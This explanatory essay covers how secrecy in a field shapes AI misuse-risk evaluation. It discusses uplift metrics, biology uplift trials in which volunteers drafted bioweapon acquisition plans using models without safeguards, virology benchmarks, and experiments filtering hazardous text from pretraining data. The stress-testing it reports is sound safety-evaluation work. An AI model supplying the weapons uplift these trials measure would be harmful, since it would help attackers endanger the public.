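# How secrecy in a field of knowledge affects the evaluation of AI misuse risk

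## What an evaluator must know to measure misuse risk

A misuse evaluation is a test of whether an AI system helps people do serious harm, such as making a weapon, breaking into a computer network or committing fraud. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and outside specialists run them too. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts.

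Whoever marks a test of misuse risk needs to know which answers are right, and who can know that depends on the field. Biologists publish most of what they find. Governments keep much of nuclear weapons design secret by law, banks and their supervisors hold records that outsiders never see, and every laboratory depends on skills that nobody has written down. So the openness of a field affects both how much a model can add to what people could already do and how much an evaluator can find out about that addition.

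*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the three methods evaluators mostly use: automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. In an automated assessment, software gives the model questions or tasks and scores the results. In red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model. An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. All three methods need a threat scenario, a task, something to compare the result with, and a way to tell good answers from bad.

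### The parts of an evaluation

The threat scenario states who the attacker is and what they are trying to do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks for the type of actor, the route to harm and the AI capability that would matter. Its sample scenario involves a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree. These details matter because a professional chemist may learn nothing from a model that teaches this group a great deal.

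*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of Amazon's models in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) domains. Non-experts each received a fictional attacker's life history and motives and wrote a plan covering a fixed chain of steps. One group used only a search engine, another had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Specialists who did not know which group a plan came from graded each step. Some of the model's output reached the level of expert instruction in all four domains, but the researchers confirmed a material gain over public tools only in the radiological one, a difference that a test of the model's answers alone would have missed.

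The evaluator also chooses which steps a scenario includes. Gupta and colleagues included production in their chemical, biological and radiological chains but not in their nuclear chain, which runs from acquiring resources to transport, a border crossing and personal protection. They explain that real cases inspired the nuclear scenario, and they do not mention secrecy as a reason. Still, a result from that chain does not show whether a model helps anyone build a nuclear device.

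Evaluators cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they use a proxy task, a harmless task that needs similar skills. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of synthesising a pharmaceutical or culturing low-risk bacteria. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) adds that performance on the proxy must correlate with the capability of concern. This correlation is hard to establish. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose placing tasks in a common space according to their similarity, then checking that a proxy predicts performance on nearby tasks before extending the finding to the dangerous one. Extending it is still an inference, and whoever makes it needs to know what the dangerous task involves, which secrecy may prevent.

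The baseline is the comparison condition, usually people with internet access and no AI model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) considers a web search a fair baseline for attackers with little training, and suggests specialist textbooks and documents that are not on the open internet for skilled ones. Some developers prefer to compare a new model with models already on the market. The paper warns against relying on that comparison for models whose weights anyone can download, because each release would make the next one look acceptable while the total risk kept growing.

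Last, an evaluator needs ground truth, the correct answers or real outcomes against which graders mark the work. Sometimes graders can observe the outcome, such as whether a program runs or a culture grows. Otherwise an expert has to write an answer key or judge the work. The graders in the Amazon trial estimated the chance that each step would succeed for plans that nobody was going to carry out, so their estimates can be no better than their knowledge of how such plans work in practice. Vaccaro and colleagues list "hidden ground truth" among the difficulties that separate research on malicious tasks from research on benign ones.

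If an evaluator publishes the answers to a test, the next model may train on them or look them up, and its score then no longer reflects skill alone. Bengio and colleagues name this problem, called contamination, as one reason cyber benchmarks can overstate what a model can do, and researchers have since measured the effect in that field. Keeping the answers private protects the test but prevents outsiders from checking it. Trial methodologists use "contamination" for something else. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), it occurs when members of the control group use an AI model they were not supposed to have.

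### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with only the resources they already have. Suppose people with internet access score 20 points out of 100 on some task, and comparable people who also have the model score 50. (These scores and all those in the table below are invented.) The uplift is 30 points as a difference (50 − 20), or 2.5 as a ratio (50 / 20).

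The difference and the ratio are both correct, but they can lead to opposite decisions. Raman and colleagues use the difference. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, they treat as intolerable a rise of at least 25 percentage points in accuracy, completeness or the chance of success. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, and give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be designed to detect.

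| Score without the model | Score with the model | Difference | Ratio | Rise of 25 points or more? | Fivefold or more? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 50 | 30 | 2.5 | yes | no |
| 60 | 90 | 30 | 1.5 | yes | no |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 5 | no | yes |
| 0 | 30 | 30 | no finite value | yes | yes |

The bottom row matters most for secret fields. If the necessary knowledge is not public, the baseline group may score zero, and the ratio then has a zero denominator. Vaccaro and colleagues read the result as infinite and treat it as a sign that the model has given people an ability they did not have before. That is a reasonable warning sign but a poor measurement, because a rise from 0 to 1 gives the same result as a rise from 0 to 90. The difference between the two groups' scores distinguishes those cases, but it ignores how rare the ability was to begin with.

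Raman and colleagues also have a rule that uses a third number, the score of a human expert. Their threshold is the point where a model raises a novice's score halfway to an expert's, provided the gain is at least 10 points. If experts score 80 on the invented task, a rise from 20 to 50 covers 30 of the 60 points between novice and expert, which exactly meets the threshold. To apply this rule, an evaluator needs experts who are willing to take the test, and experts in a classified field may not be free to do so.

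A shared definition of "uplift" would help evaluators, but organizations use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* documents three uses. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute reserves the term for harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses a related term, marginal risk, for the risk that a new tool creates compared with existing technologies.

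### Kinds of secrecy

An evaluator may lack access to knowledge for different reasons. The most formal is classification, in which a government legally restricts information to people who have a security clearance and a need to know it. In the United States, nuclear weapons information has its own legal category, Restricted Data. Classification also restricts evidence about AI. Bengio and colleagues note that relevant data are often classified, particularly data on how states use AI, and that researchers who study AI assistance with weapons may unintentionally break national security law or a weapons treaty.

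Companies keep secrets for commercial reasons and protect them with contracts and physical security. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) lists trade secrets and national security among the commonly accepted exceptions to the general preference for spreading knowledge. Financial supervisors also keep the records they collect from banks confidential. Even when these records contain nothing dangerous, an evaluator can't open them to check whether a model's answer matches what happened at a bank.

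Researchers also voluntarily withhold findings when they believe publication would create an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. Bostrom, who introduced the term, distinguishes the hazard of specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, from the hazard of a general idea. With an idea, just learning that something is possible may be enough for a capable person to work out the rest. He also describes an attention hazard, in which pointing to a dangerous possibility can raise the risk even if the facts are already public.

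On 5 December 2026, for example, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). They had told the US government and are keeping their methods secret. In Bostrom's terms, they withheld the data but released the idea, presumably because defenders need the warning to switch to newer standards.

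Evaluators withhold parts of their own tests for the same reason. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a brief from an industry consortium, recommends publishing the research question, the general method and the main findings. It recommends sharing fully specified threat models only with trusted networks of experts and agencies, and private data sets with an even smaller group. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to examine that claim. To address this conflict, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company give the sensitive details to an independent body, which would include its assessment of them in the public report.

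Tacit knowledge is the practical know-how that people gain by doing a task and rarely write down, such as a technician's sense that a culture looks wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews controlled laboratory studies and finds that tacit knowledge remains a substantial barrier, even though AI systems beat experts on some computer-based biological tests. Nobody is hiding this knowledge, so a clearance or a confidentiality agreement doesn't help an evaluator obtain it. The evaluator has to find people who have done the work or observe volunteers attempting it in a laboratory.

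### What secrecy does to the model and to the evaluator

Secrecy limits what a model could have learned, because developers train models largely on text they can obtain. It also limits what an evaluator can check. Either limit can easily apply without the other, though people often confuse them. An evaluator with a security clearance can grade answers about classified facts that no model was trained on. A model's output might also include a correct classified fact, leaked or worked out from public science, that an evaluator without clearance mistakes for a plausible invention.

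The first effect leads to two competing predictions about uplift. A model very likely has published knowledge, but this should add little because the baseline group can read it too. A model probably lacks secret knowledge, so this should also add little, but it would add a lot if the model had it, since the baseline group has no other way to get it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 95% chance of knowing a published technique, and that this knowledge would add 4 points over a web search. The expected gain is 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 points. If a secret technique would add 60 points and the model has a 2% chance of knowing it, the expected gain is 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 points. At a 10% chance, the gain is 6 points, and the secret field becomes the more worrying one. Which field is more worrying therefore depends on a probability that an evaluator without access to the secret knowledge has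 very little means of estimating.

Both predictions rest on assumptions that may be wrong. The prediction about published knowledge assumes that people can find and use what they are free to read. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model may reduce the time, skill and judgement a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a coherent plan, and that could be worth far more than 4 points. The prediction about secret knowledge assumes that a model can give out only what somebody put in. The cryptographic findings are evidence against this, at least in mathematics. The companies say the weaknesses had always been in the underlying mathematics, so finding them did not require a leaked document. A model should get less far by reasoning from public principles when a secret depends on measurements that only a government laboratory has made, though it is hard to say how much less.

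### A task with four hidden steps

The second effect is on the evaluator. In a hypothetical case, a harmful task has ten necessary steps, and the evaluator knows enough to grade six of them. The other four are classified, confidential, or matters of tacit knowledge.

If the model, working alone, fails one of the six visible steps, that is evidence that it can't complete the whole task unaided, because every step is necessary. The evaluator doesn't need to know anything about the hidden four to conclude this. McCaslin and colleagues use the term "rule out" threshold for this kind of result, in which a model that does badly on an easy test of an ability probably lacks the ability. The inference holds only if the testers got the model's best performance and the visible step fairly represents the real one.

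If the model passes all six graded steps, its chance of completing the whole task depends entirely on the four ungraded steps. If it has an independent 90% chance of completing each one, its chance of completing all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. At 50% each, the chance is about 6%, and if the model cannot do one of the steps, it is zero. A perfect score on the graded steps is consistent with all three cases. Similarly, in McCaslin and colleagues' sample report, a score below the threshold is strong evidence that the ability is absent, while a score above it is only minor evidence that the ability is present and a reason to test further.

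Uplift is even harder to measure. If people without the model complete three of the six visible steps on average, and people with it complete five, the visible uplift is two steps. But the model might also raise the number of hidden steps people complete from none to four, or mislead them so badly that it falls from four to none, so the uplift over the full task could be anywhere from minus two to six steps. A model that fails a visible step might still help greatly with a hidden one. That would matter little to a novice, who would still be stuck at the visible step, but an experienced attacker who can already do all six visible steps may need help only with the hidden four.

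## Biology: an open literature tested with human volunteers

Biology has more public evidence on uplift than chemistry, nuclear weapons, cyber or finance, largely because the field is open. Biologists publish their methods along with their results, so an evaluator can write an answer key from public papers. Many people without a security clearance know enough to check that key, or to take the test themselves and set an expert baseline. Evaluators can also find safe tasks that require the relevant skills. For instance, a volunteer can try to produce a type of virus that is used in gene therapy and doesn't cause disease. This involves many general virology techniques, and a laboratory instrument can show whether the attempt worked.

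Openness is also a reason to expect little uplift, since the control group can read the same literature the model was trained on, and the developer may even have removed the hazardous parts from the training text. In trials with volunteers, this expectation was mostly wrong for written work, where novices with a model did far better than novices with a search engine. For laboratory work, the one large trial so far was inconclusive.

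### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives the results of a trial in which participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models. The test group had a version of Anthropic's model Claude without safeguards. Graders at the consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

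Controls scored 25%. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, and those with the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. Anthropic gives these as 1.70 and 2.53 times the control score. Both are below 2.8 times, the level Anthropic had set as calling for ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards.

Opus 4 fell only slightly short of the threshold. With controls at 25%, the threshold corresponds to a score of 70% (2.8 × 25), which is within the range of Opus 4's 63% ± 13 points (50% to 76%). A small change in the control group's score would also have changed the result. If the controls had scored 22.5%, 63% would have been exactly 2.8 times as high. Raman and colleagues instead treat a rise of 25 percentage points as intolerable. Opus 4's rise of 38 points would have been well over that limit, while Sonnet 4's rise of 17 points would have been under it.

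Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 anyway. In a later post, its Frontier Red Team said this was a precaution, because the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background who were trying to develop such weapons.

Every participant's plan in the Opus 4 trial also contained critical failures. A rubric score measures how much of a good plan someone has written, and a plan can earn most of the points and still contain an error that would make it fail. A score of 63% therefore does not mean a 63% chance of success, and the actual chance may be far lower.

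Anthropic gives three reasons why it remains uncertain about the real risk. It doesn't know who the attackers would be or how skilled they would be. Experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. The company also has to test proxy tasks instead of the dangerous ones. None of these reasons involves classified information, and all three would remain if every biology paper were free to read.

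Anthropic did not repeat the trial for the later Claude Opus 4.6. It saves its more expensive uplift trials for models behind its frontier, where the result could determine which safeguards apply. The figure of 2.53 is therefore for a model from May 2025.

### Questions about practical knowledge

Written questions are much cheaper than trials, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the question set developers cite most often in the documents discussed here. It comes from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting and excludes explicitly hazardous material. Of its 279 questions, 172 require images, which leaves 107 for a model that reads only text.

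Each question has between 4 and 10 statements, and the test-taker has to pick out every true one and no false one. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except a language model or a colleague. They averaged 22.1%. Because one mistake fails the whole question, someone who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time will get the question right only about 22% of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. All the models in Anthropic's February comparison beat the experts, and the company now reports the score only to show the trend.

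A model's score alone doesn't show what a person could do with the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave the VCT and seven other sets of computer-based tasks to 57 biology novices, with up to 13 hours for the longest. On the VCT, novices with only internet access scored 5.1%, novices who also had models scored 27.7%, and experts in the same study scored 22.2%. Across all the tasks, the researchers report that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate, raising their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Those percentages give a ratio of only about 3.4, so the 4.16 appears to be a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), which is always larger than the ratio of percentages when accuracy improves.

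The sample is a weakness because only ten people, all from non-science backgrounds, answered the written questions, and some of the study's participants had experience testing and prompting models. Even so, participants did not use the models to their full ability. On a molecular biology test, novices with models to help them scored 25.3%, while the best model working alone scored 49.2%.

For one long virology design problem in the study, the researchers gave both groups the published paper that described the underlying method. The uplift disappeared, with novices scoring 0.582 without models and 0.534 with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants given the paper had to read it rather than search the literature. If so, much of what a model adds in an open field is finding the right source among many. The evidence is thin, because the team accidentally left out a required part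 of the instructions to the human participants and some models refused the task.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the safety document for a model that browses the web, describes an unpublished multiple-choice set that the company wrote with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI wanted the questions to be unanswerable from a search of the literature. To answer the tacit-knowledge questions, a person would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field. Only someone who had tried the protocol would know the answers to the troubleshooting questions. A consensus of experts scored 80%, and a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. The model scored 68% without browsing and 72% with it, better than most individual experts but worse than experts who pooled their judgement. These results date from February 2025, and models have improved a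 great deal since.

Multiple-choice questions are a slightly odd way to test tacit knowledge, because somebody had to put the knowledge into words to write the question, and the model only has to recognise the right answer. The format clearly matters. When OpenAI took 108 questions about errors in common laboratory protocols from another benchmark and asked for short written answers instead of choices, the same model scored at most 28%, well below the median expert's 42%. Neither format tests whether a person would notice a culture going wrong or could do anything about it.

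### A randomised trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory biology. The researchers' organisation, Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, textbooks and videos, but the researchers blocked AI tools. The 77 in the model group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that filter hazardous content.

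The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours. Participants worked alone on five tasks: accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing the harmless gene-therapy virus, and measuring RNA. Staff gave them safety training and told them the goal of each task, but not how to reach it. Participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who measured the samples did not know which group had produced them.

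The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production). Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The main result shows that the work was very hard for novices in both groups, but it is only weak evidence that models made no difference.

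Other measurements modestly favour the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group did better on 21 of them. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated the model group's success rate on a typical task at 1.42 times the internet group's, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers used this analysis because so few people had completed the tasks, which is a reason to treat the estimate with caution.

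### Why written work and laboratory work give different answers

| Test | Without a model | With a model | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written attack plans, Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 25% | 63% | 2.53 |
| VCT questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Cell culture (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Three central laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

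Participants in all of these tests used models of roughly the same generation, so progress in AI doesn't explain the spread.

Part of the difference between the two trials' results comes from how they were graded. Deloitte's graders gave partial credit. Under pass-or-fail grading, everyone in the Opus 4 trial would have failed, because they all made critical failures. Hong and colleagues used pass or fail as their main outcome, but when they counted partial progress, the model group also came out ahead. On this reading, the two trials agree more than their headline numbers do. In both, models helped people get further, but hardly anyone fully succeeded.

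Anthropic has since run a trial that counts fatal errors directly, described in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. Biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or defence, had up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. The method is already in the literature, so graders could mark the protocols against a known answer. They looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The twelve people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these failures, and the ten with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The six with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable, and even the best protocol had two critical failures. The company adds that "a significant protocol-to-execution gap remains even with a perfect-scoring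 protocol".

Part of that gap comes from the people using the models. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question, whereas experts write benchmark questions in technical language that already gives part of the diagnosis. Participants who used models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less confident in them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

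The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous project. But they could work only four hours a day, could not study at home, and used models that newer ones have since surpassed. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

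### The dispute over tacit knowledge

How reassuring the laboratory result should be depends largely on whether people can acquire tacit knowledge only through practice. If so, a novice with a model that answers every question correctly will still be far from a finished product, and evaluators can reasonably discount high test scores. Chan and colleagues' review of laboratory studies supports that view.

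Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reject the view that the need for tacit knowledge limits the risk. They argue that safety assessments that rely on this view, and on inadequate benchmarks, may create a false sense of security. Their cases include a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They also point to past efforts to document the steps for producing contagious viruses. If people can write the know-how down, it is no longer tacit, and a model can presumably pass it on.

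The Active Site trial offers some evidence for both sides. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. For that task, tacit knowledge was a smaller barrier than specialists had thought. But almost nobody completed the whole sequence of tasks. A lack of tacit knowledge may be one cause. Incorrect written information may be another, since the models frequently gave participants the wrong sequences and reagents in the DNA task. A better model could correct those errors without participants becoming more skilled. The published results don't separate the two causes.

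Zhang and colleagues think that models may already be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge. But their volunteers did everything on a computer, so the study provides little evidence about the nonverbal part of the skill. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be more informative than further argument from either side, especially if novices had enough time for more than a handful to finish.

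### Anthropic's current assessment

Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons became somewhat less reassuring during 2026. In February it rated the risk "very low but not negligible". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers to its August risk report and calls the risk "low, but still not negligible". The company says it is difficult to be fully confident whether the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make such weapons. It acts as if the model could, and relies on safeguards to keep the risk low. But the August report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

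For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic tests whether a model could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. It judged that the earlier Claude Mythos 5 could not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, because the model produced few novel ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Biology experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time.

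One of the exercises behind this judgement used a deliberately harmless task. Five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the general biologists. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise had no comparison group working without it to test this.

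The experts' ratings also have a weakness, because even in an open science an expert can supply reliable ground truth only for a fairly narrow area. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found that users caught the model's errors if they knew how to challenge it and otherwise carried them forward. In the earlier exercise with Mythos Preview, several experts concluded that the model helps most where the user knows least. One of them warned that this may be an illusion, since people have trouble seeing errors outside their own field.

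### The secrecy that evaluators create

Biologists publish the underlying science, but evaluators keep many of their questions about it private, mainly to prevent contamination. During Zhang and colleagues' study, a few participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on one benchmark early and asked participants not to look at the answers for the other. OpenAI points out that keeping questions out of the training data is no longer enough when models can browse the web. Questions about where novices get stuck may also be an information hazard, because they would show an attacker what to learn.

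A model that scores 72% on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge set, whose answers are supposedly known only to practitioners, has either learned something that isn't plainly stated in the literature or faced questions that were less obscure than their writers believed. These explanations have very different implications for risk, but outsiders can't see the questions, so they have no good way to choose between them.

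Scores are also hard to compare. In February 2025, OpenAI used 350 virology questions from SecureBio with a single correct choice each, and a version of its model without safety training scored 62%. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the VCT, where the test-taker must find every correct statement. Because the formats differ, the lower score doesn't mean that models have made no progress since then. Scores can also change between versions of the same test. When Anthropic updated its implementation of the VCT, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and that is probably right, but outsiders can't check.

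Some flaws in a test are visible only to people who can inspect the grading. Anthropic plans to retire an automated test of DNA design because its grading software may pass designs that would not work and reject some that might. The company found this problem itself, and if it had not disclosed it, the public would have seen only the score.

The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, shows how much an outsider can assess from public evidence. The reviewers agree that the model probably can't replace world-leading specialists. But they note that this conclusion depends heavily on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic has not disclosed any independent assessment of its biological and chemical findings. For some other risks, such as a model acting autonomously, the company gave outside organisations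 a near-final version to examine. The reviewers want a third party to see the unpublished data, question the company and publish its own conclusions, as SecureBio did for a recent Anthropic risk report. Since the obstacle is mostly confidentiality rather than classification, Anthropic could probably arrange this by contract.

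## Language models trained without hazardous biology text

The human trials in biology can't show how much of a model's help depends on biologists having published their work. Researchers can find out by training two similar models, one on ordinary text and one on the same text with the hazardous biology removed. AI developers call the removal "data filtering" and study it mainly as a safeguard. It is also the closest thing to an experiment on openness, because the filtered model is trained on roughly the text that would have been available if biologists had kept part of their field secret.

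### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. The researchers work at the AI research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns, and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

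The strictest filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a list of about 6,200 associated with biological threats. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. In a test sample, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about something else. The filtered model therefore also missed a good deal of harmless science, so the results show the effect of removing some of that science along with the hazardous subject.

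The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark of facts related to weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Filtering lowered the model's score from 52.8% to 39.9%, still well above guessing. Much of the remaining score may not reflect knowledge, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models all answered the same 32% of the questions correctly without seeing the question. When the researchers excluded that 32%, filtering lowered the score from 43.2% to 34.7%. They also hid the options and checked which of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability, scoring each answer separately. On this version, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered one 24.4%, no better than chance.

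Filtering barely changed the average score on four general tests, which went from 56.1% to 55.5%. The average rose slightly, to 57.9%, when the final training phase used a more selective filter and other scientific documents replaced the removed ones. This suggests that the models' knowledge of the hazardous subject came from a fairly small part of their training text, and that filtering can remove this knowledge without making them worse at other things.

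The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing subject when the researchers trained them further on about 300 million tokens of papers about it. This resistance lasted for the whole run of 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is not a large amount in absolute terms, and that a different attack might have worked better.

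The filtered models lacked the facts but could still use them when given them. In another test, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then showed their own models the relevant abstract with each question. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, so the results are little evidence of whether a filtered model could combine many sources into a plan. But they do mean that a filtered model with a search tool can recover some of what the filter removed.

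O'Brien and colleagues give the partly reassuring reply that a person can find any information a search tool can, so the model adds little. The written trials in biology give reason to doubt this, because novices with a search engine did much worse than novices with a model.

### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar comparison, run at Anthropic in the same month, that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. A small language model scored each document for harmfulness, and the researchers removed those above a threshold. They trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, with and without the filter. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points) and did not significantly lower scores on general knowledge, science,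 code or prose.

Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model scored 5.8. Applying the same calculation to both experiments makes them easier to compare.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Share of the score above chance that disappeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All WMDP biology questions (O'Brien and colleagues) | 52.8% | 39.9% | 46% |
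| Without the easily guessed questions (O'Brien and colleagues) | 43.2% | 34.7% | 47% |
| With the options hidden (O'Brien and colleagues) | 36.3% | 24.4% | all of it |
| WMDP questions on several weapon types (Chen and colleagues) | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |

The smaller effect Anthropic found is hard to interpret because the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to remove, and because the two teams used different filters and questions. Chen and colleagues could have set a stricter threshold, but overly aggressive filters mainly harmed the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

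The researchers also had trouble deciding what counted as hazardous. They had no labelled examples, so they asked a language model to write harmful and harmless documents and tested their classifiers on those. The classifier that did best on these invented documents performed disappointingly on real ones. When the researchers added it as a second check, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the unfiltered model did. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies accurate labelling at scale as the critical difficulty with filtering. A filter, like a test, needs ground truth from someone who knows the subject.

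### Whether general knowledge can replace missing text

Both experiments used models far smaller than the ones companies now sell, and the important question is whether a much more capable model could infer information missing from its training data.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size on medical text. With the finest-grained filter, which removes single words and phrases, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With a filter that removed whole documents, it matched an ordinary model trained with about one thirtieth of the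 computing power. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). Their method stores what a model learns from virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics papers in a separate module, which the developer can later delete. A model without its virology module was about as bad at predicting virology papers as one never trained on them, and the gap between models with and without the module grew with model size.

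However, filtered models can still know more as they get bigger, even when the gap grows. Suppose, with invented scores, that a small model gets 40 points when trained with the hazardous text and 35 without it, while a large model gets 90 and 60. The gap has grown from 5 points to 30, yet the large filtered model knows much more than the small unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford's filtered models kept improving at medical text as they grew, only more slowly. Misuse risk depends on whether the filtered model is good enough to help someone cause harm, which can't be judged from the size of the gap.

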